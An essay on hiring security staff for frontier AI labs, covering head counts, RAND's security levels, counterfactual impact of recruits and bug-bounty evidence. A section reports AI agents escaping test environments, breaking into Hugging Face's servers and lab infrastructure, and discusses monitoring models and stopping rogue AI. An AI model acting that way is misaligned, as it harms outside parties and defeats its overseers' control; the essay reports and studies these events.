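Chaver's estimate of about 120 people, or 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, is the best available count. It implies that the average contributor spends between a third and a half of their time on this work. Chaver listed organisations working on each problem and estimated how many people at each one contributed to relevant projects. The ranges for the shortlisted problems add up to between 88 and 150 people, so "about 120" is the middle of a fairly wide range. The estimate dates from after July 2025, because the post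 mentions the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published that month.

The numbers vary a lot by problem:

- 30 to 40 people on keeping model weights and algorithms from being stolen
- 30 to 50 on preventing tampering with models
- 2 to 10 on controlling who may use powerful models and chips
- 20 to 30 on verifying how others use their computing power
- 5 to 15 on using AI workers safely when nobody can be sure of their loyalty
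- 1 to 5 on detecting and stopping an AI that is running without permission

Chaver called the investigation relatively shallow and said it had probably missed independent and non-public research. Missing non-public research matters a great deal for frontier labs, because they keep most of their security work secret. The count also includes only work done with existential risk in mind, so it might leave out a former counterintelligence officer who guards Anthropic's weights every day but thinks of the job as protecting trade secrets. The 30 to 40 people counted as working against theft are therefore far from everyone who protects model weights.

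The shortage of motivated people is most believable for the last item on the list, securing computers against rogue AI. Chaver thought people outside the AI safety community were highly unlikely to work on this, though that may be changing as companies give AI agents more access and need to control them for ordinary business reasons. Conventional security staff, by contrast, will work on preventing theft whatever they think about catastrophe, because companies have commercial reasons to stop thieves. Chaver also listed reasons to doubt the value of security work in general, including that a superintelligent AI might get past any security measure, and that tighter security might concentrate power or provoke a pre-emptive attack.

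### Will AI tools end the shortage?

The number of security staff an organisation needs is roughly the amount of work divided by how much one person can do. AI tools increase both. If the tools let each person do three times as much while the work doubles, the organisation needs a third fewer people. If the work grows sixfold instead, it needs twice as many.

AI already does part of the job. ISACA found that 37 percent of European organisations use AI to automate threat detection and response, up eight percentage points from 2025, and that 35 percent use it for routine security tasks. In an ISC2 survey from July and August 2025, 63 percent of security teams already using AI tools said their productivity had risen significantly. The tools have improved a great deal since then.

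AI may well explain part of the recent fall in job adverts for penetration testers, who break into systems to find their weaknesses, but the figures can't show how much. Adverts for testers fell by nearly half between 2025 and 2026, according to Help Net Security, and AI is now very good at finding weaknesses. But adverts for chief information security officers also fell in the same period, by 39 percent, from 4,632 to 2,832, and AI has hardly taken over their jobs. Deidre Diamond, who runs CyberSN, attributed the swings in hiring of security leaders mainly to turnover among other executives.

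Experts who can direct AI tools are in greater demand. Adverts for AI security engineers rose by 268 percent, Infosecurity Magazine reported, though at about 2,400 they are still only 1 percent of the total. OpenAI wants its insider-threat engineers to automate investigations from start to finish, and Anthropic expects its insider-risk investigators to use its model, Claude, to work faster. An expert who can do this may replace several junior analysts and so become more valuable.

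Junior analysts become the experts, so if companies stop hiring beginners, they could face a worse shortage of senior staff in ten years. But AI could be doing the senior work by then too.

AI also adds to the work by finding more flaws. In April 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and it began working with a small number of partners to repair critical software before releasing the model more widely. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing and install it on every affected machine. AI can help with all of these steps, but a lab that installs an unchecked fix on its training cluster could lose days of expensive computation. The work should eventually shrink once defenders have cleared the backlog of old flaws, unless AI-written software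 adds new ones as quickly as they remove them.

Attackers have AI tools too. In ISACA's survey, 38 percent of respondents said their organisations faced more attacks than a year earlier, and 71 percent of organisations had never rehearsed for an incident involving AI. Aernout Reijmer, ASML's former security chief, told Reuters that security chiefs' top priorities had become countering AI-driven hacking and protecting data as their companies adopt AI. He said this can leave less time for other dangers, such as a spy befriending an executive.

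In October 2026, ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, still considered AI's effect on future demand for security staff an open question, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026). The order in which the labs' shortages will ease is easier to guess. Reading logs, searching code for flaws and writing detection rules produce results that people can check, so AI will probably take over most of that work first. Interviewing a suspected employee, vetting a new colleague or persuading an executive to accept a slower but safer system depends more on trust and authority, and the people who do those things well are often the experienced staff who are scarce now.

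Frontier labs also have an unusual need for people to oversee their AI agents, because an agent that monitors a company's systems may have wider access than any employee. A lab can use one model to monitor another, but it still needs someone who can tell whether the monitoring model works. Chaver estimates that no more than about 20 people have significantly advanced work on controlling AI workers and stopping rogue ones.

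## Can labs simply hire conventional security staff?

A shortage of security engineers who worry about AI catastrophe matters to labs only if that worry makes them better at the job, and there is a good case that it mostly doesn't. Banks pay their guards, supervise them and tell them what to guard, without requiring them to care about the stability of the financial system. A frontier lab can do the same, and can offer more money and prestige than almost any other employer. It also has a commercial reason to hire well, because it could lose a great deal of money if a rival obtained its models.

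Some of a lab's leaders may also worry about harms that wouldn't cost the company money, such as a terrorist running a stolen model. They can include these in the lab's threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how they might get in. Security staff can then work from the threat model whatever they think about AI. On this view, a lab needs a few leaders who care about these harms and many staff who are good at security. It would lose very little if a safety-motivated engineer turned down a job, because an equally skilled conventional engineer would take it.

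The commercial incentive is the weakest part of this case. RAND accepted in 2024 that companies had always had a commercial reason to secure their models, but warned that the public's interest went further and that adequate security would take far more investment than labs were on course to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theft of a model would cost the lab $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and that a $1 billion security programme would make the theft 10 percentage points less likely. On average, the programme would save $5.5 billion in total, but only $500 million of that would go to the lab, so a lab that considered only its own money wouldn't pay for it.

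But this gap affects how much security a lab is willing to pay for, not whom it can hire. Conventional engineers would build the $1 billion programme as well as anyone if the lab paid for it. The gap is therefore a good argument for regulation, or for having leaders who care about the public, but a weaker argument for hiring engineers who care about the public.

### Whom the labs have hired

In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, according to Constantin. That claim and the one about Anthropic's recruits from US intelligence both come from the Financial Times, which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans and gave no numbers.

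The chief information security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic have long careers in corporate security. Dane Stuckey, formerly of Palantir, joined OpenAI in October 2024 and at first shared the title with Matt Knight, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024). Anthropic's Vitaly Gudanets spent over a decade at Google, where he became vice president of security engineering, and later nearly four years at Netflix, as Hill reports. His deputy, Jason Clinton, also came from Google, where his last job was protecting the Chrome browser's infrastructure, including from advanced persistent threats, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Jason Clinton*. RAND wanted a security team at SL3 to have that experience.

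These careers show that labs can attract experienced people, but not what attracted them. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* quotes a statement in which Stuckey spoke of helping to develop "safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities). According to The Stack, Gudanets said he would help AI development happen "safely and responsibly". New executives usually praise their employer's mission, so I wouldn't read much into either remark.

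News reports often mention these hires together with board members and advisers, who do a different job. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. A director can question executives and press them to spend more, but doesn't run the defences. Anthropic's advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Anthropic (2025) said when it announced the council that members would help the US government and its allies use AI, which is a different task from guarding Anthropic's own models. Cohen and Luber may well give useful advice about spies, but their appointments are weak evidence that Anthropic can staff a security team.

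There is some evidence that conventional methods work. On September 30, 2026, a specialist team searching an OpenAI conference room for surveillance equipment found a hidden audio recorder, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). It had been installed only about two days earlier, according to the FBI complaint described in The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. OpenAI then used its own AI models to trace the device to one of its engineers, who has pleaded not guilty. Counterintelligence staff have long searched rooms for bugs, and they can do it well without having an opinion about AI.

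### How much of the work is standard?

One reader of Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 post had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring. The reader thought that anyone who wanted to know how to encrypt servers rented from Amazon could probably find an expert, perhaps for more than $200 an hour. The reader therefore guessed that Open Philanthropy was looking for something much rarer, such as someone who could invent new cryptographic methods.

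The authors replied that they mostly wanted something in between, a "security officer" who could think through unusual threat models, plausibly including targeted attacks by states, and develop partly custom systems to match. The officer would also train users and ask them how much inconvenience they could tolerate. Contractors could do some of the more standard work. Both sides therefore agreed that ordinary hiring could cover the standard work, and the open question was how much other work would remain.

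Another reader asked which jobs would be good preparation. The authors suggested work that involved many different kinds of problem, very capable attackers and some development of new solutions. A conventional career can provide all three kinds of experience. Clinton's job at Google, for instance, clearly provided experience with very capable attackers.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) gives a better idea of how much of a frontier lab's security work is standard. It sets out 262 controls, or specific security requirements, for protecting model weights from organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that covers areas such as system access, staff vetting,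 building security and choice of suppliers. RAND intends labs to be able to introduce the controls in stages within six to twelve months.

A lab that started from nothing would have to complete about five controls a week to finish in a year, or ten a week to finish in six months. Existing labs already have many of these controls. The work mostly requires a large, competent department and good project management. Engineers who have prepared a cloud company to sell to the US government will have done much of it before.

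Using a standard catalogue doesn't prove that the work is standard, though. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level, uses the same catalogue, partly because this let it list only what was new. RAND's timetable and the choice of attackers are better evidence that the work is standard. Banks and software companies have dealt with criminals and dishonest employees for decades, and a plan that takes a year can't depend on many unsolved problems. The timetable is still only an estimate, and no lab has had a full year to test it. OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or below SL3 in December 2026, more than two years after RAND defined it, so being able to hire the right people evidently doesn't guarantee that a lab finishes the work.

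Many of the attacks on a lab are ordinary too. In October 2026 an intruder got into Anthropic through another company's business software, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). Anthropic said that it cut off the access the same day, and that the intruder reached some sales, personnel and IT systems but no source code or model weights. Almost any large company could have been attacked this way, and a good conventional team would know how to handle it.

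### What changes at SL4 and SL5

At SL4 a lab faces leading state hacking groups and needs people who can discover zero-days. Few people can do that well, but a rich lab can hire them or sometimes buy a whole company of them. The Straits Times reported that in October 2026 OpenAI was in early talks to acquire Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. A skilled researcher can find a flaw in an operating system without caring what the computer is used for.

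Money and better recruitment don't solve every problem at this level. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for AI that could automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The likely reason is that strict security slows research, so a lab that adopted it alone might fall behind.

SL5 is much harder. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack on the scale of a thousand highly expert people working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft would cut the most sensitive research systems off from all outside networks. Inside those systems, the weights would sit in even more isolated enclaves,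 each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave.

A lab can't get all of this by hiring:

- **Chips.** The processors need security features that take years to develop, so a lab has to persuade chipmakers to include them while the designs are still open.
- **Vetting.** The draft has five tiers of checks on staff, the upper ones with interviews of the employee and of referees. Its authors consider this the closest that a private company can get to a government clearance, and they don't know whether it is enough.
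- **Poisoned data.** Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has tampered with. The draft requires labs to quarantine and check outside data, and to invest in research on detection.

RAND is more optimistic about the narrower task of running finished models securely. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that labs and governments could build SL5 facilities for this now with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component meets its specification. The facilities would have limited connections and fixed software and would admit few people, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be poorly suited to a lab's daily research.

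Very few people can do this work, but they learned their skills in industry, universities and government. Most are chip designers, specialists in formal methods or people with experience of state espionage. An employee's concern about AI catastrophe is no substitute for specialist expertise or classified threat assessments. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks the labs would benefit from the government's help with both, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

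### When the intruder is the lab's own AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed three cases, listed on its *Security* page, in which a Claude model had reached real systems from a test environment.

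Conventional security still helps against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a distinct kind of insider threat, but say that defences against states also address much of this threat. For example, a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or a model is trying to copy the weights. Their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, though they will probably add some later.

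Investigating a model differs from investigating an employee. A former FBI agent can look into a suspect's debts and foreign contacts, but a model has neither. A lab can, however, put a model in the same situation hundreds of times and see what it does, which nobody can do with a human suspect. Designing such tests and interpreting the results takes knowledge of how models behave, which a career in counterintelligence doesn't normally provide.

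OpenAI divided its own investigation in roughly this way. OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers including CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, were helping to establish what the models had done on its network and on Hugging Face's. It asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI had plenty of money and security staff and still wanted help from AI safety researchers, though one investigation doesn't prove that every lab needs both kinds of expert.

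The case for conventional staff is weakest when the work is investigating AI misbehaviour. Many of the people who understand such misbehaviour started studying it because it worried them, so a lab that looks for the expertise will tend to find people who share that worry. But the lab needs them for their expertise. As more companies run into trouble with AI agents, more people will learn to investigate the agents simply because it is a good job.

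### Does motive add anything to expertise?

Up to SL3, a lab can hire conventional security staff, as long as it hires enough of them and lets them finish the work. At SL4 it also needs some rare specialists, whom it can probably find by paying well. At SL5 it needs even rarer specialists, along with help from chipmakers and perhaps the government. Controlling the lab's own AI takes people who understand how models misbehave. Once a lab has decided to do all this, there is little reason to think an expert worried about AI safety would do it much better than an equally good expert who wasn't.

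Motive could matter more in deciding how much security to aim for. An engineer working from a list of 262 controls has fairly little to decide about which attackers to take seriously, but somebody first has to choose between SL3 and SL5, and customers are unlikely to ask for SL5. People near the top of a lab make most of those choices. When Rahul Patil joined Anthropic from the payments company Stripe as chief technology officer, Anthropic put him in charge of product, computing infrastructure and security. An engineer several levels below can argue for a costly precaution, but someone in Patil's position has much more say in whether the lab adopts it.

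This supports the idea of putting a few people who care at the top and skilled staff below them, but only if those leaders still care when security delays a product. If they don't, motivated engineers might at least keep raising the subject.

Labs can sometimes find people who are motivated by AI safety and also have a conventional security career. Thiergart and colleagues thank, among others, Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, and Jarrah Bloomfield for helping with the SL5 draft. Bloomfield wrote 80,000 Hours' 2023 career review and now works at Anthropic after a time at Google. The list doesn't show who contributed what, but Bloomfield at least has both an interest in catastrophic risk and experience at the kind of employer a conventional recruiter would look for.

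A strong motive can also make an employer nervous. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026). One said all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, and another said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

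None of the three was on the security staff, and the public facts don't settle who was right. But security staff often have access to a company's most sensitive systems, and an employer may hesitate to give that access to someone who might put another cause first. If the lab were hiding a dangerous weakness, though, the public might prefer that person to a conventional employee who kept quiet.

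## How much can one more specialist change?

A recruit's value is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what would have happened otherwise. This difference is their counterfactual impact. For a job protecting model weights, it is roughly:

*fall in the chance of a serious breach with the recruit − fall with the replacement − any loss where the recruit would otherwise have worked*

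Zabel and Muehlhauser's condition that a recruit be better than their replacement leaves out the job that the recruit gives up.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are ten routes to a lab's weights. An attacker tries all of them and has a 10 percent chance of success on each, independent of the others. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35 percent, so the chance of a breach is 65 percent.

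An engineer who closes one route completely lowers the chance of a breach to 61 percent. An engineer who halves the attacker's chance on all ten routes lowers it to 40 percent, about the same as closing five routes. Each closure also lowers the chance of a breach by more than the one before, from 4 percentage points for the first route to 10 for the last. One more specialist may therefore be worth more to a lab that has already closed most of the routes.

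Suppose the recruit would halve the chance on all ten routes, a gain of 25 percentage points. If the lab would otherwise have hired someone who achieved 80 percent of that gain, or 20 points, the recruit adds 5 points.

If the job would otherwise have stayed empty, the recruit gets credit for all 25 points. Many real cases fall in between. If the lab would have needed six months to find the replacement, a recruit who stays for two years contributes 25 points for the first six months and 5 points for the remaining eighteen, or about 10 points on average. This estimate is slightly too high, because colleagues usually cover the most urgent work while a post is empty.

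The answer also depends heavily on how good the replacement is. The recruit adds about 1 point if the replacement would have achieved 95 percent of the gain, and 12.5 points if the replacement would have achieved half. A safety-motivated recruit with the same skills as the replacement adds nothing unless their motive leads them to act differently, such as by guarding a route that the replacement would have ignored.

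The recruit's other options matter too. If they would otherwise have worked at a rival lab with an equally dangerous model, and would have been 5 points better than the replacement there as well, their choice of lab makes no difference overall. If they would otherwise have protected an online shop, the loss is much smaller, at least in terms of catastrophic risk. The formula leaves out the benefit of freeing the runner-up to work elsewhere, where they may improve another lab's security.

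New staff also bring some risk. In Nevo's calculation, going from 50 trusted employees to 51 raises the chance of a leak by about 0.7 percentage points. A recruit adds to the lab's risk only if the job would otherwise have stayed empty, because anyone else hired for it would have brought the same risk. Even then, the added risk is small compared with a 25-point gain.

### When the attacker picks the easiest route

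In the example, every fix helps a little because the attacker tries every route and the routes are independent. But real attackers often compare routes before choosing one. Suppose the attacker makes only one attempt, and one route offers a 30 percent chance of success while the other nine offer 10 percent each. Closing one of the nine changes nothing, because the attacker would have used the easy route anyway. An engineer who closes the easy route lowers the chance of a breach from 30 to 10 percent. Closing another route after that doesn't lower it further, because eight equally good ones remain.

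Two engineers could therefore work equally hard, and one could contribute 20 points while the other contributed zero because they worked on the wrong problem. Knowing where a lab is weakest is thus very valuable. The replacement is also harder to judge, since someone with slightly worse technical skills but a better threat model could easily do more good.

Routes can also share a weakness. If five of the ten rely on the same system for checking identities, an engineer who strengthens that system makes all five harder to exploit. So the effect of one specialist depends a great deal on how the parts of a defence depend on each other.

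### Varian's three cases

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares three ways in which several people's efforts can combine to keep a system working. He illustrates them with the walls of a city:

- **Total effort:** there is one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' efforts.
- **Weakest link:** the wall varies in height and the attackers come over the lowest part, so only the smallest effort counts.
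- **Best shot:** there are several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Security depends on the sum of two people's efforts in the total-effort model, on the smaller effort in the weakest-link model, and on the larger effort in the best-shot model.

Varian doesn't match particular security jobs to the cases, but doing so is fairly easy. The table also uses invented scores to show how adding a fifth person changes a team of four whose work on some task scores 5, 5, 5 and 2.

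| Case | Security tasks that roughly fit | Team of four | With an average recruit (5) | With an excellent recruit (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Reading alerts, testing code for flaws, reviewing who has access | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| Weakest link | Updating every machine, guarding every copy of the weights, spotting fraudulent emails | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best shot | Designing a barrier that every thief must pass, working out how a hidden intruder got in | 5 | 5 | 9 |

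The average recruit helps only where security depends on the team's total effort, while the excellent recruit also helps where it depends on the team's best idea. Where security depends on the weakest member's work, neither recruit improves it just by joining, because somebody still has to help the colleague who scored 2 or take over that colleague's work.

The Berkman Klein Center's *The Economics of Information Security*, a summary of a paper by the security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, applies the same reasoning to software. One careless programmer can introduce a flaw that ruins a program, while testing may depend on everyone's combined effort. Software companies should therefore hire more testers and fewer but better programmers.

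#### Why an architect or leader can matter more

A security architect decides how a lab's systems fit together. If the architect puts the weights behind a hardware limit on outgoing data, the limit slows down every thief who tries to copy the weights over the network, however the thief got in. That resembles halving the attacker's chance on all ten routes in the worked example, which cut the risk by 25 points. An analyst who closes a single route cuts it by 4. If each has a replacement who would be 80 percent as effective, the architect's own contribution is 5 points and the analyst's is less than 1.

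Leaders matter for a different reason. In Varian's model, people choose how much effort to make by comparing its cost with what they personally gain if the system works. When security depends on the weakest link, it sinks to the level chosen by the person with the least to gain relative to the cost. At a lab, this might be a researcher who finds security checks a nuisance and is in a hurry to finish an experiment. Adding people makes this worse, since a larger group is likely to include somebody who cares even less. (Varian found that this happens only if people differ. With identical people, the numbers make no difference.)

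Varian proposes a legal remedy for cases where the weakest link decides the outcome. A court can get everyone to make the right amount of effort by setting a standard of care and making those who fall short pay for the damage. A head of security can do something similar inside a company by setting a minimum standard and refusing access to anyone who doesn't meet it, but one more analyst can't, however good they are.

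The comparison has limits. Lab employees have managers and salaries, so they have less freedom to shirk than the people in the model. A leader's wide reach also makes a bad appointment more harmful. In the best-shot model, a poor idea does no harm because only the best one counts, but a real lab usually has to choose one design, and an overconfident architect may choose a bad one for the whole lab.

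Varian also considers an attacker who decides how hard to try. If effort is less of a burden for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attempts. If it is more of a burden for the defender, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacker still keeps trying. A specialist who makes defence easier could therefore make a huge difference when the two sides are closely matched, and very little when they aren't. A criminal gang might be close to giving up, but a large state probably isn't.

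### How much do specialists differ?

The argument for hiring a few outstanding people holds only if the best people are much better than the next best. Nobody has published figures on how much individual members of a lab's security team achieve. The closest large datasets come from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws.

In bug bounty programmes, a minority of participants find a large share of the flaws. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (Hata, Guo and Babar, 2017) counted the rewards earned by 2,504 people in 82 programmes. The top 20 percent earned 64 percent of the rewards, while about 60 percent of people earned only one. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) describes a similar pattern in Facebook's programme and 61 on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for many companies. The 7 percent of participants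 who had sold at least ten flaws made 39 percent of all sales. At Facebook, the top seven people sold an average of 39 flaws each in 45 months.

These counts treat all flaws alike, but some are worth far more than others. Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, found that the average visible payment on HackerOne was $1,047 but the median was only $300, so a few large payments pulled up the average. If the best researchers also find the most serious flaws, as Trail of Bits reports, then the counts understate how much researchers differ.

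But the counts also depend on how much time each participant spends looking. Someone who finds ten times as many flaws as another may be no more skilled and simply spend ten times as long. The top seven at Facebook earned an average of only about $34,000 a year from bounties, so Trail of Bits thought the top earners were more likely to be security professionals with a side job than people living on that income.

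The figures also exaggerate what would be lost without the top researchers. Programmes generally pay only the first person to report a flaw. Without a top researcher, somebody else would have found some of the same flaws a little later, but payment records can't show how many.

#### Stars and crowds

Other researchers looked at similar data and stressed the value of the crowd. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on HackerOne. They found very unequal output: among the more productive researchers, each doubling of the number of flaws found made people who had found that many about three times rarer. Yet no single researcher found most of the flaws in any one programme, and programmes with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many discoveries. Maillart and colleagues concluded that researchers complement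 one another, because each brings different skills and soon runs out of flaws that those skills can uncover. (Some of the effect could run the other way, since software with many flaws attracts more people to look for them.)

In *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors* (2014), Zhao, Grossklags and Chen examined 16,446 reports by 3,254 people on Wooyun, then the main Chinese website for disclosing flaws in web services. According to Route Fifty's *More white hats improve security, researchers demonstrate* (2015), they concluded that the community as a whole, rather than a few experts, played the key role, and they advised companies to attract as many people as possible.

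The two views are compatible. In Hata and colleagues' data, a company that had employed the whole top 20 percent would have received 64 percent of the reports. But it might have missed many of the flaws behind the other 36 percent, and an attacker may need only one. Outstanding individuals are worth having, but a company still needs a reasonably large and varied team.

#### What attracts the best people

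Google raised its bug bounties in July 2024, which let economists study who responds to money. The highest reward for a flaw in its most sensitive systems went from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied 957 flaws that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024 in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Reports about the most sensitive systems rose from one every three months to more than three a month.

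The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them found many more flaws than earlier newcomers had. Experienced participants also turned to more valuable flaws. When Wang and colleagues left out Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty programme in October 2024, the rise in serious flaws remained but the rise in the total disappeared. They couldn't tell whether the productive newcomers were more skilled or just worked harder for more money.

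For a lab, this is mildly encouraging evidence that money can attract unusually productive people. But Wang and colleagues also left open whether Google's own engineers and tools would have found the serious flaws anyway. If Google would have found most of those flaws soon afterwards, the newcomers made little difference, even if their output was impressive.

Hata and colleagues provide a little evidence about motives other than money, from a survey of seven very active contributors. Those who concentrated on a few products tended to say that they used the products, liked the organisation and wanted to make the software secure. They typically spent several days on a flaw, while those who moved between many programmes spent half a day at most and cared mainly about the reward. People who care about what they protect may therefore work more slowly and in more depth. But seven people are too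 few to settle that, and several of the committed contributors worked on a browser, which may take longer to break than a website. One committed contributor also said they would consider selling a flaw elsewhere for a high price, so attachment to a product doesn't guarantee loyalty.

#### Project Zero

Google's Project Zero shows how much a small, carefully chosen team can do. Its researchers look for zero-days in widely used software, including other companies' products. Motherboard's *How Google Changed the Secretive Market for the Most Dangerous Hacks* reports that the team had around a dozen people in 2019 and had helped find and fix more than 1,500 flaws in five years. That is about 25 per researcher per year if the team was always that size, compared with about 10 for the top seven people in Facebook's programme. One member, Ian Beer, found more than 30 flaws in the iPhone's operating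 system between 2016 and 2018.

The comparison is unfair to the bounty hunters, who probably worked part-time, but the flaws Project Zero reported were often much harder to find and exploit. *Make 0day Hard*, Project Zero's talk on its first five years, gives the example of Gal Beniamini's work on Broadcom's wifi chips. In about six and a half months, Beniamini found a way to take control of a phone over wifi without its owner doing anything. The work led Broadcom to improve how it handles security reports and gave phone makers a reason to isolate the chip better from the rest of the phone.

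Project Zero's record is good evidence that a dozen excellent people can improve software used by hundreds of millions. It is weaker evidence of how much difference any one of them made, because Google could choose from some of the best researchers in the world. If Beer had gone elsewhere, Google would probably have hired another very good researcher, and nobody knows how many of those 30 flaws that person would have found.

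### Finding flaws and defending a lab

Someone who finds many software flaws may not be good at protecting a lab's models. They can choose a promising target and need to find only one weakness, while a defender has to worry about all of them, including the dull ones. Protecting models also involves vetting new colleagues and guarding buildings, and a talent for breaking into iPhones is little help with either.

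Even Project Zero says the number of flaws it finds is not a satisfactory measure of its success. According to Schoen (2022), a member of the team, the number of its reported flaws that were fixed fell from 199 in 2019 to 63 in 2021. Its researchers largely choose their own targets, and a year spent on one difficult system may improve security more while producing fewer reports, so the fall doesn't mean they had become two-thirds less useful.

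The number of remaining flaws also matters. If a program has thousands, an attacker can easily find another when a defender fixes one. A researcher who worked for a company selling hacking tools told Motherboard that Project Zero made flaws rarer and so raised their price, which made such companies richer. Project Zero concluded in 2019 that attacks using zero-days had become harder, but still weren't hard.

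Project Zero considers its structural improvements at least as important as its bug reports, and by 2019 it counted more than 50 such improvements. They include ways of isolating risky software and of removing a whole type of flaw at once. For example, the team reported more than 200 flaws in Flash, a program that played video and animation in web browsers. It also used those results to speed up a change to Google's Chrome browser, after which Flash ran only if the user clicked on it. That change gave some protection even against unreported flaws. A count of the flaws a team reports doesn't include this kind of design work.

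All these figures also predate the AI tools that now find flaws in large numbers. If a lab can use a model to search its code, a person's ability to find one more flaw matters less, and their judgment about what to fix or redesign probably matters more. Studies that compare organisations' security staffing with the breaches they suffer come closer to measuring defence than these figures do.

Finally, a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it, and that is often not the person who found it. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, found that one bounty platform evaluated reports exceptionally fast but that the websites took a long time to fix the flaws. Software makers fixed 93 percent of the flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021, in an average of 61 days. Schoen thought software makers might treat Project Zero's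 reports as more urgent than others, partly because the team publishes the details if a company misses its 90-day deadline. A specialist inside a frontier lab can't normally threaten to publish the lab's weaknesses, and so needs the authority to get them fixed, or a boss who has it.

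## What do other organisations show about security staff and breaches?

Nobody has published a study that compares AI labs' security teams with the thefts the labs suffer. There are too few frontier labs to compare, and they keep most of the necessary figures secret. Researchers have instead studied hospitals, universities and ordinary companies, and many have found that good security and senior technology staff are associated with fewer breaches. This link was hard to find because better-protected organisations often look worse in the raw data.

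### Why the raw numbers mislead

Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, compared 1,435 American organisations that had suffered a data breach with 87,628 that had not. The breached organisations advertised an average of 3.2 security jobs a month, and the others 0.3. But the breached organisations were much larger, with about 129 job adverts of all kinds a month against 11, and security jobs made up between 2 and 3 percent of the adverts in both groups. Large organisations hire more staff of every kind and have more to steal, so the difference in security adverts does not show that security staff cause breaches.

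Companies also often hire security staff after a breach. A researcher who counts staff and breaches at the end of the year therefore finds more breaches at companies with more security staff, but can't tell whether the hiring or the breach came first.

Better security teams also notice more intrusions. The number of breaches an organisation reports is the number of intrusions, times the share it notices, times the share of those it discloses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak team lets in ten intruders and notices three, while a strong team lets in six and notices five. If both disclose everything they notice, the strong team reports two more breaches even though it let in four fewer intruders. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm can produce spurious results for reasons like these.

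The detection problem is especially bad for trade secrets. American states require companies to tell people when their personal data leaks, so researchers have many of those breaches to study. Bana and colleagues note that most breaches remain undetected or unreported, particularly when the data doesn't belong to customers. Model weights and training methods aren't customer data, so even a perfect study of reported breaches would probably miss many of the thefts that labs fear most.

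### Do security measures work?

The best attempt to get round these problems comes from Israel, where the government required 2,020 companies to answer a survey in 2020 and 2021. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied the 993 companies that knew about official security guidance issued in June 2017. The survey asked which of 20 precautions each company took and whether it had handled a cyberattack in the past year. At first, companies with more precautions seemed to have more incidents.

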